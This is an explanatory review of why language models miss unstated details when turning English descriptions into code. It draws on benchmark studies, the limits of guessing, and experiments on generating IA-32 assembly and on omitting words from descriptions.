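# Unstated details in natural-language-to-code tasks: why language models miss them

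## What a description leaves out and why code cannot

Natural-language-to-code generation means producing working programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Language models, neural networks that learn to continue text from large collections of writing and code, do this for tasks ranging from a single assembly instruction to changes across a whole software project. The code they produce often runs without errors but does the wrong thing. A common reason is that the description didn't specify a detail that the code had to.

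Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, consider the request "write a function that returns the maximum value in a list" and ask what the function should return when the list mixes integers, decimal numbers and text. For a list holding 5, 7.5 and "pear", the largest integer is 5, the largest number is 7.5, and the last item in alphabetical order is "pear". Python's built-in maximum function stops with an error on this list because Python does not compare text with numbers. For an empty list, the function could return nothing, return zero or stop. A version of this request is task 294 in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises that researchers use to compare models. The models that Richter and Papadakis tried kept writing functions that return the largest number, but the tests accept only the largest integer.

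An English description can omit details like these and still be useful, but code has to settle them. On every input, a program returns something, stops with an error or runs forever, and any of these may or may not be what someone wants. Even if a programmer never thinks about the empty list, their code determines what happens to it. Adding a parameter only moves the choice to the parameter's default or to whoever calls the function, and a comment can record an assumption without changing what the code does. Assembly language requires even more choices, including which register (a small named storage cell inside the processor) an instruction uses and whether that register holds a value or an address. A model that answers with code therefore settles every unstated detail, whether or not it has a reason for its choice. It can avoid this only by withholding the code, for instance to ask the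 user a clarifying question.

The description is the text a model receives. Research papers also call it a prompt, an issue, a request or an intent. Here, "intent" means what the person wants the code to do, whether or not the description says it. Richter and Papadakis write I(d) for the set of programs that are feasible interpretations of a description d, including the intended program. They treat two programs as the same interpretation if both give the same output on every test input, so renaming a variable doesn't create a new interpretation. A description is underspecified when several programs that behave differently satisfy it equally well.

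Whether an open slot does any harm depends on the user. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) identifies a problem only when some programs meet the stated requirements but the user would reject them. If nobody will ever pass the function an empty list, leaving that case open does no harm. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) likewise limits underspecification to the omission of essential requirements. It adds that developers who did not care to specify a behaviour may still expect it to stay the same from one day to the next.

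Omission is one of several ways a description can be unclear. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a study of coding agents (models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps), distinguishes wording that allows several readings from the complete absence of key information. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) add contradiction as a third defect, and they introduce each defect into an MBPP task that originally asks for the volume of a triangular prism.

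- With the word "triangular" gone, the description is incomplete, and the model wrote a function that expects the caller to supply the area of the base.
- With the prism turned into a three-sided form "stretched across a distance", the description is ambiguous, and the model computed the area of a triangle and forgot the stretching.
- With a demand for code output mixed with a demand for a textual formula, the description is contradictory, and the model returned both.

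Someone has to add the missing information to an incomplete description, or choose between the possible meanings of an ambiguous one. If a description is contradictory, someone has to drop a requirement, because no program can satisfy them all.

### Where the missing detail can be found

What a model can do about a gap in a description depends on where the missing detail can be found, if it can be found at all. Often convention supplies it. To show GPT-4 how to make a description incomplete, Larbi and colleagues shorten a request to sort a list of integers in ascending order to a request for "a sorted version". Almost everyone who reads the shorter request would still sort in ascending order.

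To measure how far models can rely on convention, Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some out of each prompt, and checked whether GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather in travel advice. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the tasks were explaining code, advising travellers and describing products, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a current model writes code. The ranking is more believable than the exact figures, because a habit that suits nearly every answer is easier to learn than a rule for a corner case. Such habits can also change between releases. When the prompt did not ask for output that a reader could skim,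 a later release of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than an earlier one.

Other details can be found in the surrounding text or code. One programming task from Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, involves moving a reader's note to another work that already has a conflicting note. A programmer can work out what counts as a conflict from the database, which identifies each note by user, work and edition. Two notes conflict when all three match.

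Sometimes only the user knows the missing detail. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task about a scrolling log window that asks for a flag showing whether the window is following the newest entries. The description covers only the case where automatic scrolling is on, so it doesn't say whether the flag should be true when the view is at the end but automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution, which is the code a benchmark treats as correct, makes the flag false in that case, but all 30 attempts that Yao and colleagues audited made it true. Both readings are coherent, and one more sentence in the description could have settled the matter.

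The last place is the grader's tests, and a detail found only there may be one that no user ever had in mind. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an issue that reports a crash on an out-of-range year. The developer's fix returns the text "0-0-0", and the tests require exactly that text, but the issue never mentions it. Tests can also require a particular name for a helper function. The log window's author could have answered a question about the flag, but the person who reported the crash presumably had no opinion on "0-0-0", so asking would not have helped the model.

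### Why competent writers leave things out

Even careful writers leave details out. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of why it works in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which treats talk as a cooperative activity in which each side expects certain things of the other. His two maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the exchange requires and to give no more than that. Similarly, if someone mending a car needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, rather than two or six.

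Grice was unsure he needed his second maxim, against giving more information than required. He wrote that too much information might merely waste time, and that a maxim about relevance might already cover the problem. But he also saw that extra information can mislead, because hearers look for the point of it. A colleague who reads "sort the names in ascending order, and do not delete any" may well wonder whether someone deleted names before. Extra requirements can also make language models less accurate. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on stated requirements could fall by 19% as a prompt stated more of them.

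The maxims work only as well as the writer's guess about the reader. Implicit knowledge is what a writer assumes the reader has and therefore leaves unsaid. An implicit requirement is something the code must do to be accepted, though the description does not state it. Yao and colleagues apply Grice to programming tasks, whose writers omit what they expect any reader to infer, much as customers never ask for features they take for granted. They formally define a description as underspecified for a given reader if that reader cannot infer all the implicit behaviour the writer intends. The same sentence can therefore be complete for a colleague of three years but incomplete for a newcomer, or for a model that has never seen the firm's other projects.

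Programmers also deal with unstated details when no AI is involved. Anyone who uses somebody else's software library relies on a short introduction, a few function signatures and what the blog post *The Specification Spectrum* calls "a massive stack of unwritten assumptions".

### The ceiling on guessing

Where the answer is only in the user's mind, simple arithmetic limits how often any model can be right. Suppose many people send the same description d and each of them wants exactly one behaviour b. Write P(b|d) for the share who want b. A model that sees only d cannot tell these people apart, so whichever behaviour it picks, it satisfies exactly the share who wanted that one. Hence

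accuracy on d ≤ the largest P(b|d).

Choosing at random cannot beat always choosing the most probable behaviour, a rule statisticians call the Bayes classifier. A model that produces each behaviour b with probability q(b) is right with probability Σ q(b)·P(b|d). This is a weighted average of the shares P(b|d), so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

If 70% of users want one option and 30% want the other, the best strategy is to choose the first option every time, which is right 70% of the time. A model that samples, giving each option as often as users want it, is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The missing information, measured as entropy (−Σ P·log₂P), is 0.88 bits, slightly less than the one bit that a yes-or-no answer carries when both answers are equally likely. One good question to the user would supply it. When a description has several independent gaps of this kind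 and the code must get all of them right, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each gap.

| Independent 70/30 gaps | Best guess right | Sampling right | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 0.88 bits |
| 2 | 49% | 34% | 1.76 bits |
| 5 | 17% | 7% | 4.41 bits |
| 10 | 3% | 0.4% | 8.81 bits |

The ceiling is probably higher in real tasks than in the lower rows. Preferences cluster, and if the same 70% of users want the common option in every slot, the ceiling stays at 70% however many slots there are. Many users would also accept either option. If 56% insist on the first option, 24% insist on the second and 20% would take either, guessing the first satisfies 76%.

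Training can only partly close this kind of gap. Preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, moves its output towards what the average user wants, and Kobalczyk and colleagues point out the risk for users who want something else. In the example, such training can raise accuracy from 58% to 70%, but the same 30% of users then get the wrong program every time.

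Context can raise this limit, although training cannot. With additional material c, such as the rest of the repository or an earlier message, the limit becomes the largest P(b|d,c), which is 100% if c settles the choice. Partial context helps less than one might expect. Suppose half the requests come from projects where 95% want the first option and half from projects where only 45% do. The overall split is still 70/30, and giving the model the project type raises the limit only from 70% to 75%.

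The ceiling separates two failures that look identical in a table of results. A model that is wrong 30% of the time on the bare 70/30 request failed because it lacked information, and no better model would do better. If the repository settles the choice, the same error rate means the model failed to use information it had. The spread of a model's answers does not show which failure occurred. Kobalczyk and colleagues note that a model may produce many different programs from a clear description simply because the problem is hard.

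Nobody knows P(b|d) for a real task, so researchers need a substitute. Yao and colleagues use the models themselves as readers. They fault the description if a requirement is unstated and more than half of the models skip it. Otherwise they fault the attempts that skipped it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of tasks written from scratch, have underspecified descriptions. They concede that the rule is rough. Models may recognise a requirement but skip it because training did not reward untested behaviour, or they may all misread the task in the same way. In either case, the rule wrongly attributes the models' failure to the description.

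A model can also miss a detail that the description states. The description of one task from the music server Navidrome says the database needs a new column for image paths. GPT-5.6 added the matching field to the program but left out the migration, the script that creates the column.

### How the usual measures score a reasonable guess

The strictest common measure is exact match, the share of outputs identical to the reference solution character for character. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) defines it this way and treats it as a lower limit on performance. A reasonable guess that differs from the reference scores zero, and so does a program that behaves identically but gives a variable, function or label a different name. Because exact match compares text instead of behaviour, these naming differences lower its ceiling. If a program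 in the 70/30 example also contains one variable with three equally natural names, the ceiling on exact match falls from 70% to 23%, even though the name doesn't matter to users.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark, rejects matching for this reason and runs the code against tests instead. Benchmarks usually hide the deciding tests from the model. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), the hidden tests in tasks from real repositories come from the code change that fixed the issue, and most of them confirm that one fix works without allowing for other fixes that would also work.

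Whether a reasonable guess passes then depends on what the tests happen to check. One of the DeepSWE tasks adds alerts to a program that monitors websites. After two successful checks in a row, the program must report that a site has recovered, and the report includes a counter of consecutive successes. The reference solution resets the counter just before it reports, so the counter reads 0. All seven attempts that Yao and colleagues audited reported 2. They all passed because the hidden tests check the event, the site's state and the stated reason, but not the counter. One more line in the test file, checking the counter, would have failed all seven. The Navidrome attempt also passed, because the only graded test checks whether the program collects image filenames, and that test never touches the database.

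The main score on most benchmarks is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes all the tests. One wrong guess on a tested detail fails the whole task, so the multiplication in the table applies to every gap the tests check. The more general pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k programs passes, so it rewards variety, which doesn't help a user who receives only one program. On the single 70/30 gap, a model that always gives the common option stays at 70% with two attempts, while a model that samples at the users' rates rises from 58% to 79%.

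*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) gives some idea of how much failure on hidden tests comes from gaps of this kind. Dong took 110 Python programs that passed the visible tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two benchmarks of short functions, but failed the hidden ones, and had other models audit them repeatedly. Auditors from three groups of models flagged nothing wrong in 57 of the programs. In 44 of those 57 (77%), the hidden tests expected a value that the description didn't specify. This percentage is rough because two models assigned the labels afterward, and one of them was the agent that had run the experiments. Auditors can sometimes detect such gaps. Both labeling models attributed 68 failures in the full set to an unspecified value, and six groups of models, including the original three, flagged 43 of those 68 programs in at least one of forty readings.

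## Assembly from English: missed addressing modes and registers

An English description can leave out details of even a single assembly instruction, which is about the smallest piece of code there is. Assembly language is a readable form of the instructions a processor carries out, and each line usually does one small thing, such as copying a number or comparing two values. Studies from 2021 and 2022 trained models to write assembly from English and attributed several of the models' mistakes to implicit knowledge. The examples are short enough to check by hand, and only one of the three clearest fits that explanation.

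### Registers, operand order and brackets

The studies use IA-32, the 32-bit version of Intel's x86 instruction set. Its main registers, such as eax, ecx, edx and esi, hold 32 bits each, and parts of some registers have their own names. The lower half of ecx is cx, its lowest byte (eight bits) is cl, and the byte above that is ch. An instruction that writes to cl changes only that byte of ecx. Similarly, al is the lowest byte of eax, and dh is the second-lowest byte of edx.

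An instruction consists of a name and its operands, the things it works on. The destination comes first in the notation these studies use, so `mov eax, ebx` copies ebx into eax, and `mov ebx, eax` does the reverse. The assembler, which turns assembly into machine code, accepts both.

Square brackets normally mark a memory access. If ecx holds 5000, `mov eax, ecx` puts 5000 into eax, while `mov eax, [ecx]` copies the four bytes starting at address 5000 into eax. English often leaves this choice, called the addressing mode, ambiguous. If buff labels a memory location, "move buff into esi" could mean to load the address (`mov esi, buff`) or the contents stored there (`mov esi, [buff]`).

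### The dataset and the two models

Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues (2021) released 3,200 pairs of English descriptions and assembly code in *Shellcode_IA32*. About a tenth of the code came from books and tutorials, and the rest from public security exploits for Linux. The code uses 52 different instructions, but the two that copy a value and put one on the stack make up about half of the total. Roughly one description in six covers several lines of code.

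The researchers used the comments in a program as descriptions where its author had left them, and otherwise described the finished code themselves. The descriptions average nine words or symbols and the code four, and the researchers concede that some descriptions are too literal, since typing "push eax" is quicker than describing it. Most of the descriptions state nearly everything, so the dataset is a poor sample of what people leave out when they ask for code that doesn't exist yet.

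Shellcode is the small program that an exploit runs on the machine it attacks. A longer study of the same data, *Can We Generate Shellcodes via Natural Language?* (Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues, 2022), compared two models. Seq2Seq, an older kind of translation network, learned only from the pairs. CodeBERT, a network with 125 million parameters, had already learned from code in six programming languages, none of them assembly, and from descriptions of that code. Both models are tiny by current standards, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. The test set held 30 complete programs, or about 320 pairs.

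### Swapping names for placeholders

Before translation, the researchers ran a parser with hand-written rules that looked for register names, labels and numbers in the description and replaced each with a placeholder. For example, "Move 25 into the cl register" becomes "Move var0 into the var1 register", which the model translates as `mov var1, var0`. A last step restores the original register name and number to give `mov cl, 25`. The researchers made the same replacements in the training pairs, so a model could learn one pattern for all registers instead of one for each.

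The study measured exact match with and without this step. The other processing included deleting common words such as "the" and "onto".

| Model | No processing | Processing without placeholders | Processing with placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 39.44% | 51.55% | 82.92% |
| CodeBERT | 69.57% | 67.39% | 89.75% |

Placeholders removed about two-thirds of each model's remaining mismatches. The parser can only replace a name that the description contains, so the models had been getting details wrong that the description stated. Placeholders also leave the model far fewer distinct words to learn, so some of the gain may come from easier learning rather than better copying.

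The gain isn't universal either. In *EVIL*, Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues (2021) tried the step on a larger set of 3,715 assembly pairs with a different test set. Seq2Seq's exact match, the share of lines that were completely right, rose from 25.25% to 40.98%, but CodeBERT's stayed at 45.9%. CodeBERT's output did move much closer to the reference solutions by BLEU-4, a score for overlapping runs of up to four words, which rose from 22.72% to 82.99%.

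The step caused errors of its own when the parser missed something. One description asks for 2001Q in cx, where the Q marks the number as octal (base 8), equal to 1025 in decimal. The output lost the Q, so the code would have loaded 2001. Another description names the register cl, but the parser didn't recognise it, and the output contained a leftover "var3" in its place.

Placeholders can't supply a register that the description never names. They may even make such registers harder to produce. When the description in a training pair names `cl`, a placeholder replaces it, so the model sees `cl` itself mostly in pairs where the description leaves it out.

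### Three failures and the label "implicit knowledge"

In the first failure, from the 2022 study, the description was "Perform the xor operation between the location pointed by ecx and dh". Xor compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The reference solution is `xor [ecx], dh`, but the model wrote `xor ecx, [dh]`. Liguori and colleagues attribute the error to missing implicit knowledge, since the description doesn't mention the addressing mode.

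The model's mistake looks like a translation error. The description arguably states the addressing mode, since "the location pointed by ecx" is a normal way to put [ecx] into English. The model used brackets but put them on the wrong operand. Even a reader who overlooked the phrase could have worked out where they belong. The assembler rejects the model's line because an eight-bit register such as dh can't serve as an address on IA-32, and it rejects `xor ecx, dh` because the two registers differ in size.

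The description does not say where the result should go. `xor [ecx], dh` stores it in memory, while `xor dh, [ecx]` stores it in the register, and both are an xor between the two values. For another test description, which includes the brackets and names the destination, the model produced the right instruction, `xor [ecx + 116], dh`. This is weak evidence that the extra words helped, because the model's output for a nearly identical description, with bh in place of dh, ended with a constant instead of the register.

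In the cl failure, which comes from *EVIL*, the description asks the model to zero out ecx and then "move 25 in the lower 8 bits of the register". The reference solution ends with `mov cl, 25`, but the model wrote `mov al, 25`, which overwrites part of eax and leaves ecx at zero. The label fits here because the description never names cl, so the reader has to know what the lowest byte of ecx is called. But the description is fully specified, since "the register" can only be ecx and any manual for the processor names its lowest byte. The model may have used al because Linux programs often put system call numbers there.

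`mov ecx, 25` would have left the same number in ecx, so it is also correct if judged only by behaviour. It takes five bytes of machine code, while `mov cl, 25` takes two. People who write these programs want compact code, but this description includes nothing about size.

The bitwise inversion example comes from the first paper, *Shellcode_IA32*. The description is "Perform a bit-wise inversion of edx", the reference solution is `not edx`, and a Seq2Seq model wrote `and edx, 0`. Inversion flips every bit, so the byte 00000101 becomes 11111010, but the model's instruction sets every bit to 0. The description names the operation, although Liguori and colleagues attribute the failure to implicit knowledge that the description did not mention. The model lacked the link between the word "inversion" and an instruction called `not`. This is the same kind of mistake as another in the same set of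 examples, where the description included "greater than or equal" and the model wrote the jump for "less than or equal". The paper treats that mistake as choosing the wrong command.

A better example of a real gap is one that the model filled correctly. A description in *EVIL* specifies an xor between the program's "current byte" and dl, but not which register holds the byte's address or where to put the result. The model wrote `xor byte [esi], dl`, which matched the reference solution. The processor doesn't require esi here. Liguori and colleagues attribute the choice to convention, although they write edi in their commentary and esi in their table. A programmer who kept the address in edi could have written the same description and received the wrong code.

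### What the failure types and scores record

Liguori and colleagues sort the failures of 2022 into three types:

- **Type A:** the model gets a label, instruction, operand or delimiter wrong.
- **Type B:** the model puts the operands in the wrong order or uses the wrong addressing mode.
- **Type C:** the parser misses an identifier that the description states.

Types A and B classify what is wrong with the output, regardless of what the description said. The misplaced brackets are type B whether or not "the location pointed by" counts as stating them. The study doesn't report how often each type occurred, and its authors picked the examples by hand, so the share of failures that came from unstated details is unknown.

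The study scores syntax and meaning separately. A line is syntactically correct if the assembler accepts it, and semantically correct if a human reader judges that it does what the description specifies. CodeBERT scored 97.20% on syntax and 93.16% on meaning. On about 320 pairs, that means nine outputs the assembler would reject and thirteen it would accept although they do the wrong thing. The gap was wider for Seq2Seq, which scored 96.58% on syntax and 85.40% on meaning. An assembler rejects `xor ecx, [dh]` but accepts `mov al, 25` even if `al` is the wrong register, so a wrong register can be more dangerous than an error the assembler catches.

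Exact match, by contrast, undercounts correct outputs. CodeBERT scored 93.16% on meaning but 89.75% on exact match because readers accepted equivalents, such as `je` for `jz`, two names for the same jump. In the first paper, readers accepted `lea esi, [buff]` for `mov esi, buff`. `lea` is an exception to the bracket rule because it calculates the address inside the brackets without reading memory.

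One wrong line can break a whole program. CodeBERT got about 96% of lines right in the average test program. If mistakes were independent, an average-length program of 27 lines would be entirely right about a third of the time (0.96²⁷ ≈ 0.33). But 16 of the 30 programs had no wrong lines, which suggests that mistakes cluster in certain programs. Liguori and colleagues planned to study the effect of removing words from the descriptions and adding context from the surrounding program.

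### Low-level code from newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 sets different tasks, so its scores can't be compared directly with CodeBERT's, but models can still confuse an address with its contents. *No More Translation at Runtime* (2026) uses a language model to translate 64-bit x86 assembly into Arm assembly. In one example, the model mistook an instruction that loads a number from memory for one that copies the address of a label. When prompted to explain the code before translating it, the model produced the correct load. The explanation added no outside information, so the model already had what it needed to translate the instruction correctly.

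Models also use wrong registers when the input is code, which leaves less unstated than English does. *Guaranteed Guess* (2025) trained a model to translate x86 assembly into Arm assembly and reports virtually no syntax errors, but the model's remaining mistakes include mislabelled registers. General-purpose models did worse in *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025), where they translated ordinary source code into assembly and often used invalid registers or wrong instructions.

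The first detail missing from an English request may be which machine the code should run on. In *Mandelbrot in x86 assembly by Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Claude Sonnet 4 in July 2025 for a program in "x86 assembly" that draws a fractal out of text characters. He didn't specify the operating system, the assembler or whether the code should be 32-bit or 64-bit, and only he could have said which computer he had in mind. Claude chose 64-bit code for Linux in the notation of the assembler NASM. Willison was using a Mac, so he needed a container, a packaged Linux environment, to run it, and his first attempt failed to compile.

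Giving a model the rules of a machine doesn't ensure that it follows them. *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) gave 14 models tasks in English, each with a full instruction reference for one of five programming games. The best model, Gemma-4 31B, solved 23 of 92 tasks at the first attempt and 56 within five attempts, with error messages after each failure. In one game, which has three addressing modes, each marked by its own symbol, no model solved any of the ten tasks. GPT-5.5, as judge, rated the models' plans for that game at 1.44 out of 3 on average and their code at 0.48. Not every failure involved addressing, and one output for this game contained reasoning text instead of code. The tested models are small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

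Larger models can write working assembly for chips that are new to them. In *KernelCraft*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write short programs for three AI accelerators, chips built for the calculations in neural networks. The agents received documentation and could test and revise their code. GPT-5.2, since superseded, was the best of the four main models tested. It succeeded in 56% of attempts on one accelerator, 47% on another and 17% on the third.

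Nie and colleagues attribute the 17% partly to thin documentation. The accelerator where GPT-5.2 reached 47% had equally short documentation, but it uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that models have seen often in training. On the twelve basic tasks the two chips share, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts on the RISC-V accelerator and 16 of 60 on the other chip, even though the prompt for that chip included a worked example.

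Nie and colleagues also removed documents one at a time. On an ordinary RISC-V processor, removing the instruction set description did not change the success rate. Across all four chips, the most important supporting document described how data is laid out in memory. A model may have learned in training what an instruction does, but it still needs information about where a particular system keeps its data.

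## What happens when words are removed from the description

An experiment can show the effect of a missing word by deleting words from descriptions and comparing the code a model writes before and after. A hand-picked failure such as `mov al, 25` can't show this, because nobody ran the same request with the word put back. The group that ran the assembly studies published three experiments on missing information between 2022 and 2024. They used small models that are now long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiments still show how hard it is to distinguish a model that lacks information from one that fails to use it.

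### Verbs, keywords and names

Liguori, Improta and colleagues (2022), in *Can NMT Understand Me?*, sort the important words in a description into three classes. In "call the myfunc function", these are:

- **Action:** "call", the verb.
- **Language keyword:** "function", which gives the kind of thing involved.
- **Name or value:** "myfunc".

A reader can restore some of these words more easily than others. Deleting "function" loses nothing, because `call myfunc` is still the obvious translation. Without the verb, the reader has to guess the action and may choose the opposite of what the writer meant. Liguori and colleagues give the example of a list, which a program can create or delete. Without "myfunc", the reader has to find the function's name elsewhere, such as in an earlier line.

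They trained a Seq2Seq model on complete descriptions from the larger assembly dataset, without the placeholder step, and then altered all 305 test descriptions. They deleted the verbs in one version of the test set and the keywords in another. In a third version, they replaced some words with synonyms to change the wording but keep the information. They did not test removing names, although they expected names and values to be harder for a model to predict.

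The researchers judged by hand whether each output was valid assembly and whether it did what the original description asked. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Test descriptions | Valid assembly | Correct | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.52% | 22.95% | 66% |
| Synonyms | 87.87% | 18.36% | 70% |
| Verbs removed | 89.51% | 14.75% | 75% |
| Keywords removed | 88.20% | 20.98% | 67% |

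The model got 70 descriptions right from the full text, 45 without verbs and 64 without keywords. Only the loss from removing verbs was statistically significant. The keyword result fits the idea that keywords are mostly redundant, but the model started with only 70 correct answers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The share of syntactically valid assembly hardly changed. A model learns what valid assembly looks like from the code in its training data, and deleting words from a test description doesn't affect that knowledge. Without verbs, the model wrote shorter and simpler code, which is easier to get syntactically right. A programmer relying on the assembler to catch mistakes would have seen slightly fewer error messages, even though more of the code was wrong.

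The model also gave 14 fewer correct answers when words were replaced with synonyms, a significant drop, although Liguori and colleagues conclude that it can deal with synonyms. Unfamiliar wording can therefore reduce accuracy even when a description still contains the information. Removing verbs may lower accuracy partly for the same reason, since a sentence without a verb looks unlike the complete descriptions in the training data.

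### Two standards of correctness

Suppose someone deletes the verb from "Multiply the contents of the EAX and EBX registers" and the model adds the two numbers. The code is wrong according to the original description, but the altered description gives no reason to prefer multiplication. Liguori and colleagues measure semantic accuracy against the original description and perturbation accuracy against the altered one. The percentages in the table are semantic accuracy, so a reasonable guess counts as an error if it doesn't match the original description.

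The original description is the right standard for a user who wanted multiplication, but the altered description is fairer to the model, which was not given the verb. Using both would have helped to separate the causes of the loss. An output that fails the original description but fits the altered one is an unlucky guess, while an output that fails both is a plain mistake. The paper defines both measures but reports only semantic accuracy.

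### Training on incomplete descriptions

Improta, Liguori and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of AI Offensive Code Generators via Data Augmentation*, ran a larger experiment with about 5,900 pairs and three models, this time using the placeholder step. They deleted verbs, keywords or names from a description, but only one class at a time.

They also tried to avoid deletions that changed the meaning. In "copy 0x4 into the BL register", for example, "register" can go because BL is a register, and "BL" can go if the line before says "zero out BL", but deleting "the BL register" leaves "copy 0x4 into", which is meaningless. To automate this, they used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and kept a deletion only if the lists for the original and shortened sentences were similar enough. This check is weak because the two sentences can be about the same thing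 even if a reader of the shortened one couldn't recover the missing word.

The table gives the share of semantically correct outputs. For the last column, the researchers trained the models on altered descriptions instead of the originals.

| Model | Original descriptions | Words omitted | Words omitted, after training on omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 65% | 33% | 40% |
| CodeBERT | 69% | 32% | 48% |
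| CodeT5+ | 69% | 37% | 47% |

The average fall was 34 percentage points, which the paper reports as 34%. The models started between 65% and 69%, so they lost about half of their correct answers.

Training on altered descriptions recovered 7, 16 and 10 points, and most of that gain came from altering only a quarter of the training descriptions. Training worked much better for synonyms. After training on descriptions with synonyms, CodeT5+ scored 67% on a test set with synonyms, only two points below its original score, while on omissions it stayed 22 points below. This would be expected if training can teach a model new wording but can't supply the register the writer had in mind. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers replaced only about a tenth of the words with synonyms but tried to delete every word in a class.

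Training on omissions restored valid syntax almost completely, which made the remaining errors harder to notice. The share of CodeBERT's outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 24% on the original descriptions to 35% when words were missing, and to 46% after the training. The share also rose at both steps for the other two models.

Models sometimes failed even when the description still contained all the necessary information. When the researchers deleted the redundant word from "call _myfunc function", a model wrote `int 0x80`, an instruction that calls the operating system. After training on descriptions with words removed, it wrote `call _myfunc`. This training could also help with complete descriptions. Asked to "move the bits of ax to the right" by the number in cl, a model trained on the original descriptions wrote `mov ax, cl`, apparently because "move" usually means copying. After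 training with words removed, it correctly wrote `shr ax, cl`, which shifts the bits. Improta and colleagues suggest that the deletions made the model rely more on the rest of the sentence, including the word "right". They picked these examples by hand, and the general benefit was small. When half of the training data had omissions, CodeT5+ gained 4 points on the original descriptions, while the other two models lost up to about 2.

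The study doesn't show whether missing names do more damage than missing verbs, because it reports the correctness of the code only for all omissions together. Its results by word class cover only the descriptions, whose measured meaning changed most often when names were deleted. The researchers dropped the roughly 25% of name deletions that failed the similarity check. This may have removed many of the cases in which the name mattered most, so the effect of a missing name could be larger than the averages suggest.

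Later tests of code models have not filled this gap. *NLPerturbator* (2024) deletes letters, spaces, prepositions and words such as "the", which a reader can usually restore. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) write that far less is known about the effect of small changes to a description, such as replacing one word with a synonym, than about the effect of harder tasks.

### Putting the previous line back

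A name missing from a description may appear in the line before it. *Enhancing AI-based Generation of Software Exploits with Contextual Information* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2024) begins with a pair of descriptions. For "Subtract 8 from the current byte in ESI", the model correctly wrote `sub byte [ESI], 8`. For the next description, "Negate the result", it wrote `not var`. The `var` is probably a leftover placeholder, since the description contained no register name to replace it.

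A person would look one line up and find ESI, but would still have to work out the addressing mode. The result is the byte in memory at the address in ESI, so the instruction should be `not byte [ESI]`. The 2024 paper gives `not ESI` as the reference solution, which would flip the bits of the address instead. *Reading between the Lines* (Improta, Liguori and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the study, corrected the error. The verb "negate" is also ambiguous. It often means changing a number's sign, which the processor does with a separate instruction, `neg`. Applied to 5, `neg` gives −5 and `not` gives −6.

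Liguori and colleagues tested the value of context by training six small models on descriptions with and without earlier lines. To add context, they placed one or two preceding descriptions before the current one, separated by a marker. The descriptions without context were deliberately vague. For example, the reference solution for "Increment the value in the register" was `inc eax`. Nothing in that sentence identifies eax, so a model can only guess the register from patterns it learned in training.

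The table gives each model's exact match.

| Model | No context | One relevant line | Two relevant lines | One irrelevant line | Two irrelevant lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 45.99% | 61.07% | 47.90% | 30.15% | 35.69% |
| CodeT5+ | 59.35% | 62.40% | 62.79% | 45.42% | 47.33% |
| PLBart | 7.44% | 13.55% | 10.31% | 16.98% | 7.25% |
| CodeGen | 30.92% | 43.70% | 36.26% | 61.83% | 50.76% |
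| CodeGPT | 16.60% | 25.38% | 22.14% | 46.76% | 37.02% |
| CodeParrot | 21.76% | 27.67% | 20.99% | 54.39% | 34.16% |
| Average | 30.34% | 38.96% | 33.40% | 42.59% | 35.37% |

Liguori and colleagues conclude that context helps models fill gaps, that one earlier line is better than two, and that models can filter out irrelevant lines. Some of the results fit these conclusions. CodeBERT gained 15 points from a relevant line and lost 16 with an irrelevant one, as expected if it was using the line's content.

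An irrelevant line of context supplies no missing detail, yet the average score was higher with one than with a relevant line. With an irrelevant line, CodeGen, CodeGPT and CodeParrot each scored at least 30 points higher than they did without context. The researchers suggest that these models give little weight to an unrelated line. That could explain why the line did no harm, but it doesn't explain the gains, because a model that ignores a line should score about the same with or without it.

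Differences in the training data are another possible explanation. According to the paper, the models had the fewest training examples (770) and the lowest average in the condition without context, and the most examples (1,293) and the highest average in the condition with one irrelevant line. The other three conditions fell in between on both measures. More training could account for some of the gains, but it can't explain why CodeBERT and CodeT5+ did worse with irrelevant lines. The training data also complicates the comparison between one relevant line and two, because the models trained on 180 examples with one line and only 81 with two.

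The test descriptions differed as well. A description that follows irrelevant lines doesn't depend on them, so it may be easier to translate. In one example, the lines "Increment edi" and "Add 3 to al" come before "Jump short to switch", which names both the operation and the label. A model could translate that sentence correctly on its own, but it couldn't tell which register a description means if the description says only "the register".

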